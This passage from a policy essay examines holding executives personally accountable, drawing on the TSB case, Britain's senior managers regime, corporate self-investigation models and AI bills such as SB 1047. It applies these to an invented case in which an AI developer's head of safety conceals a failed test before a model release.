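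The board received a 972-page memo recommending the move. It contained signed statements from senior executives that their departments were ready, all identical except for an extra paragraph in Abarca's. In that paragraph, he wrote that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers did not include the letter from SABIS, so the directors could not see that it mentioned unfinished tests.

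TSB moved the data that weekend. It arrived safely, but customers had trouble with online banking, telephone banking and card payments. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them completely.

Abarca's documents made him responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS. He shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, but a written division of their duties assigned SABIS to him, so neither could say that the other should have checked. The regulator found that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter and hadn't made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after the earlier problems. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

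The regulator set Abarca's fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000. He settled early and paid £81,620, roughly a tenth of that income. TSB paid the same regulator £18.9 million. The decision on Abarca came almost five years after the migration.

In both the TSB case and the invented one, a manager faced a deadline, the people doing the work knew of unfinished tests, and the people above them received only a short assurance. At TSB, however, the regulator could hold Abarca to account for passing on an assurance without properly checking it, even without finding that anybody had lied.

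Under a similar regime, the head of safety would clearly be liable for hiding the failed test. The chief executive's position would be much weaker than under Delaware's oversight duty, which requires bad faith. The report mentioned "some remaining weaknesses, work in progress", and a reasonable executive in charge of a dangerous release would have asked what the weaknesses were, just as Abarca should have asked about the unfinished tests. If the chief executive had asked and the head of safety had shown them a forged test result, the chief executive would probably have taken reasonable steps.

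The case also suggests how much the result depends on the map of responsibilities. If the developer's documents made the head of safety responsible for testing and nobody responsible for the decision to release, the regulator might have trouble holding the chief executive to account. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the regulator criticised Abarca for his own conduct. The regulator left open whether a senior manager could be liable for failings by the people below them.

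### Evidence on the British regime, and its reform

The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving how individuals behaved. Firms also reported clearer responsibilities. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the regulator was asking firms it supervises about its own rules. The survey could not establish whether banks took fewer dangerous risks as a result.

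Few investigations have ended in public penalties. Macfarlanes reports that 47 investigations into senior managers were open in April 2022. It expected more fines within two years, but only a handful followed. In the best-known cases, regulators penalised Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower and later for misleading them about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. As with the Park doctrine in America, the authorities mostly pursue people for their own misconduct, as they did Staley, although the law also lets them punish poor supervision.

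The regime may be working even if it has led to few fines. Managers may behave better because they know that their name is on a document, and a regulator can question them without fining them. But the threat will weaken if managers conclude that regulators never carry it out.

The government and both regulators now want to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. The Financial Conduct Authority's *PS26/6* (2026) sets out the first changes, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026. They simplify the rules on statements of responsibilities, responsibilities maps and certain jobs, including Abarca's category of senior manager.

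Further changes need an act of Parliament, and the government included them in the legislative programme it announced in May 2026. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* expects them to remove from statute the separate certification rules for less senior staff, including the requirement that firms recertify those staff every year. The central principle of naming a responsible senior manager would remain. The reforms suggest that governments find this principle easier to defend than the paperwork that comes with it.

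### Making the company find out who was responsible

A regulator needs time and money to work out who did what inside a company, while the company already has the emails, drafts and witnesses. Brent Fisse, an Australian lawyer, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, built a model of accountability around this advantage in *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993). It has three main steps:

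1. A prosecutor proves that the company committed the prohibited act. The court does not yet have to decide who inside the company was at fault.
2. The court requires the company to investigate through its own disciplinary system. The company reports who was responsible, what it has done about them and how it will prevent a repetition.
3. The court judges the response. A thorough and fair one can spare the company a conviction or reduce its punishment. A company that protects its leaders or blames the wrong people faces a severe penalty.

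Fisse and Braithwaite judge the company partly by how it reacts to its offence. This avoids much of the difficulty of finding a guilty mind at the time of the act. It also makes the company's internal constitution part of the legal process, because the court has to compare the company's findings with the powers and duties the company gave its staff.

In the invented case, the developer would have both the engineer's original report and the edited one, so it could quickly identify the head of safety. Its board might prefer to dismiss this person quietly and take no further action. Under the model, the court should reject that response and ask why the engineer had no other way to report the failure, why the chief executive didn't ask about the weaknesses, and why the board committee heard about the release only afterwards.

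The main weakness of this approach is that the investigators may work for the people they should be investigating. A judge would also need technical help to tell a serious investigation from one that is only well presented. If the AI model were in public use while the company investigated, a separate authority would have to decide whether to withdraw it.

American prosecutors often suspend charges against a company in return for reforms, through a deferred prosecution agreement. In 2015 the Justice Department told companies that wanted credit for cooperating to name the individuals involved. *Jobs and Punishment*, a study of public opinion on corporate crime, reports that individual prosecutions continued to decline. Only five of the 21 agreements signed in 2018 involved charges against individuals. This suggests that asking companies to name people achieves little unless someone follows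 up, though the comparison with Fisse and Braithwaite's model is rough because no court judged the companies' internal discipline.

### Scapegoats, insurance, paperwork and recruitment

A company that has to name a responsible person may choose someone unimportant. According to *Jobs and Punishment*, only about a third of deferred prosecution agreements with public companies led to charges against individuals, and most of those charged held middle or low positions. Braithwaite found a more deliberate version when he interviewed pharmaceutical executives in the 1980s. Some American companies had what the interviewees called a "vice-president responsible for going to jail", who accepted the risk of blame and could later expect a safer job.

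The British regime partly addresses this problem by requiring banks to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, get regulators' approval for the person they choose, and give that person a job with real seniority. AI developers face no comparable check on whom they appoint as a risk owner, so they could choose someone who can't delay a release and would mainly be there to take the blame. A law on individual responsibility should therefore make the person with power over the release answerable for it, as well as the person who writes the safety report.

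Insurance and indemnities can also remove much of a fine's effect, though they can't remove a prison sentence or a ban from the industry. Delaware law lets a company reimburse an officer for a fine if the officer acted in good faith, reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests and had no reasonable cause to think their conduct was illegal. Many executives convicted without knowing about an offence could meet that test. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules forbid a firm to pay a fine the authority has imposed on an employee. Indemnities have a reasonable purpose, since few people would become directors if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. A legislature could allow indemnities for legal costs and ban them for penalties.

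Managers who fear personal liability may also write documents to protect themselves. TSB's 972-page memo, with its nearly identical signed statements, looks like an example. The bank also had three lines of defence and more than 40 consultants' reports. None of this prevented the failure, and the volume may have made the missing letter harder to notice. But the regulator later used the records to trace what Abarca knew and when. The regulator also examined the checks behind the signed statement, which gives managers a reason to spend their time on checking.

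The last objection is that good people will refuse jobs that carry personal liability. This matters more in AI than in banking, because the few people who understand frontier models well can easily find other work. Liability that fell mainly on safety staff could drive away the people a developer needs. It might also give them bargaining power, since a candidate could refuse to become head of safety unless the role came with the authority to stop a release.

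British banks have kept filling their senior jobs for ten years under the regime. Approval takes time, though the FCA reported in 2026 that it was deciding 99.7% of applications within the three-month legal deadline and 94.7% within two months. Delays would be a bigger problem for an AI developer that needed to replace a safety leader during an emergency, so a law would have to allow temporary appointments.

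### Proposals for AI executives

California's SB 1047 was the clearest American attempt to apply such rules to AI developers. An early version of the bill required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. Legislators removed the perjury penalty but kept a signed statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, requires no such signature.

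Requiring a signature would not have helped much in the invented case, because the chief technology officer could have read the edited report and signed it in good faith. Signing a false statement is perjury only if the signer knows it is false. The law would also have to require reasonable checks before signing, as the British regime in effect required of Abarca.

Britain has extended personal liability to some technology executives. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, senior managers of online services can be prosecuted if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent certain breaches by their company, such as withholding information the regulator has demanded. The act can apply to some chatbots, but it deals with harmful content and does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether to train or release a dangerous model.

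Copying the senior managers regime for AI would require more than naming responsible executives, because the regime depends on regulators who approve managers, supervise banks continuously and have a fairly settled idea of good practice. AI regulators are new, and developers still disagree about which tests are adequate. A government could start with a narrower duty, requiring each large developer to name one executive who answers for every decision to release a model and who must see the original results of any failed safeguard test. A regulator could check compliance without first deciding how safe the model was.

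Companies could introduce consequences without waiting for a law, but there is little public evidence that AI developers tie executives' pay or jobs to safety decisions. The closest well-documented example is at Microsoft. After a US government review blamed avoidable security failures for a serious breach of customers' email in 2023, Microsoft based a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses on their cybersecurity work, starting in its 2025 financial year.

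That scheme covers the security of Microsoft's products and systems, not the risks of releasing an AI model. If an AI developer copied it and tied bonuses to having few reported incidents, executives would gain by discouraging reports. A board could instead hold back part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel it if an independent review found that the executive had ignored or concealed a warning. In the invented case, the head of safety would then have had something to lose by editing the report as well as by delaying the launch.
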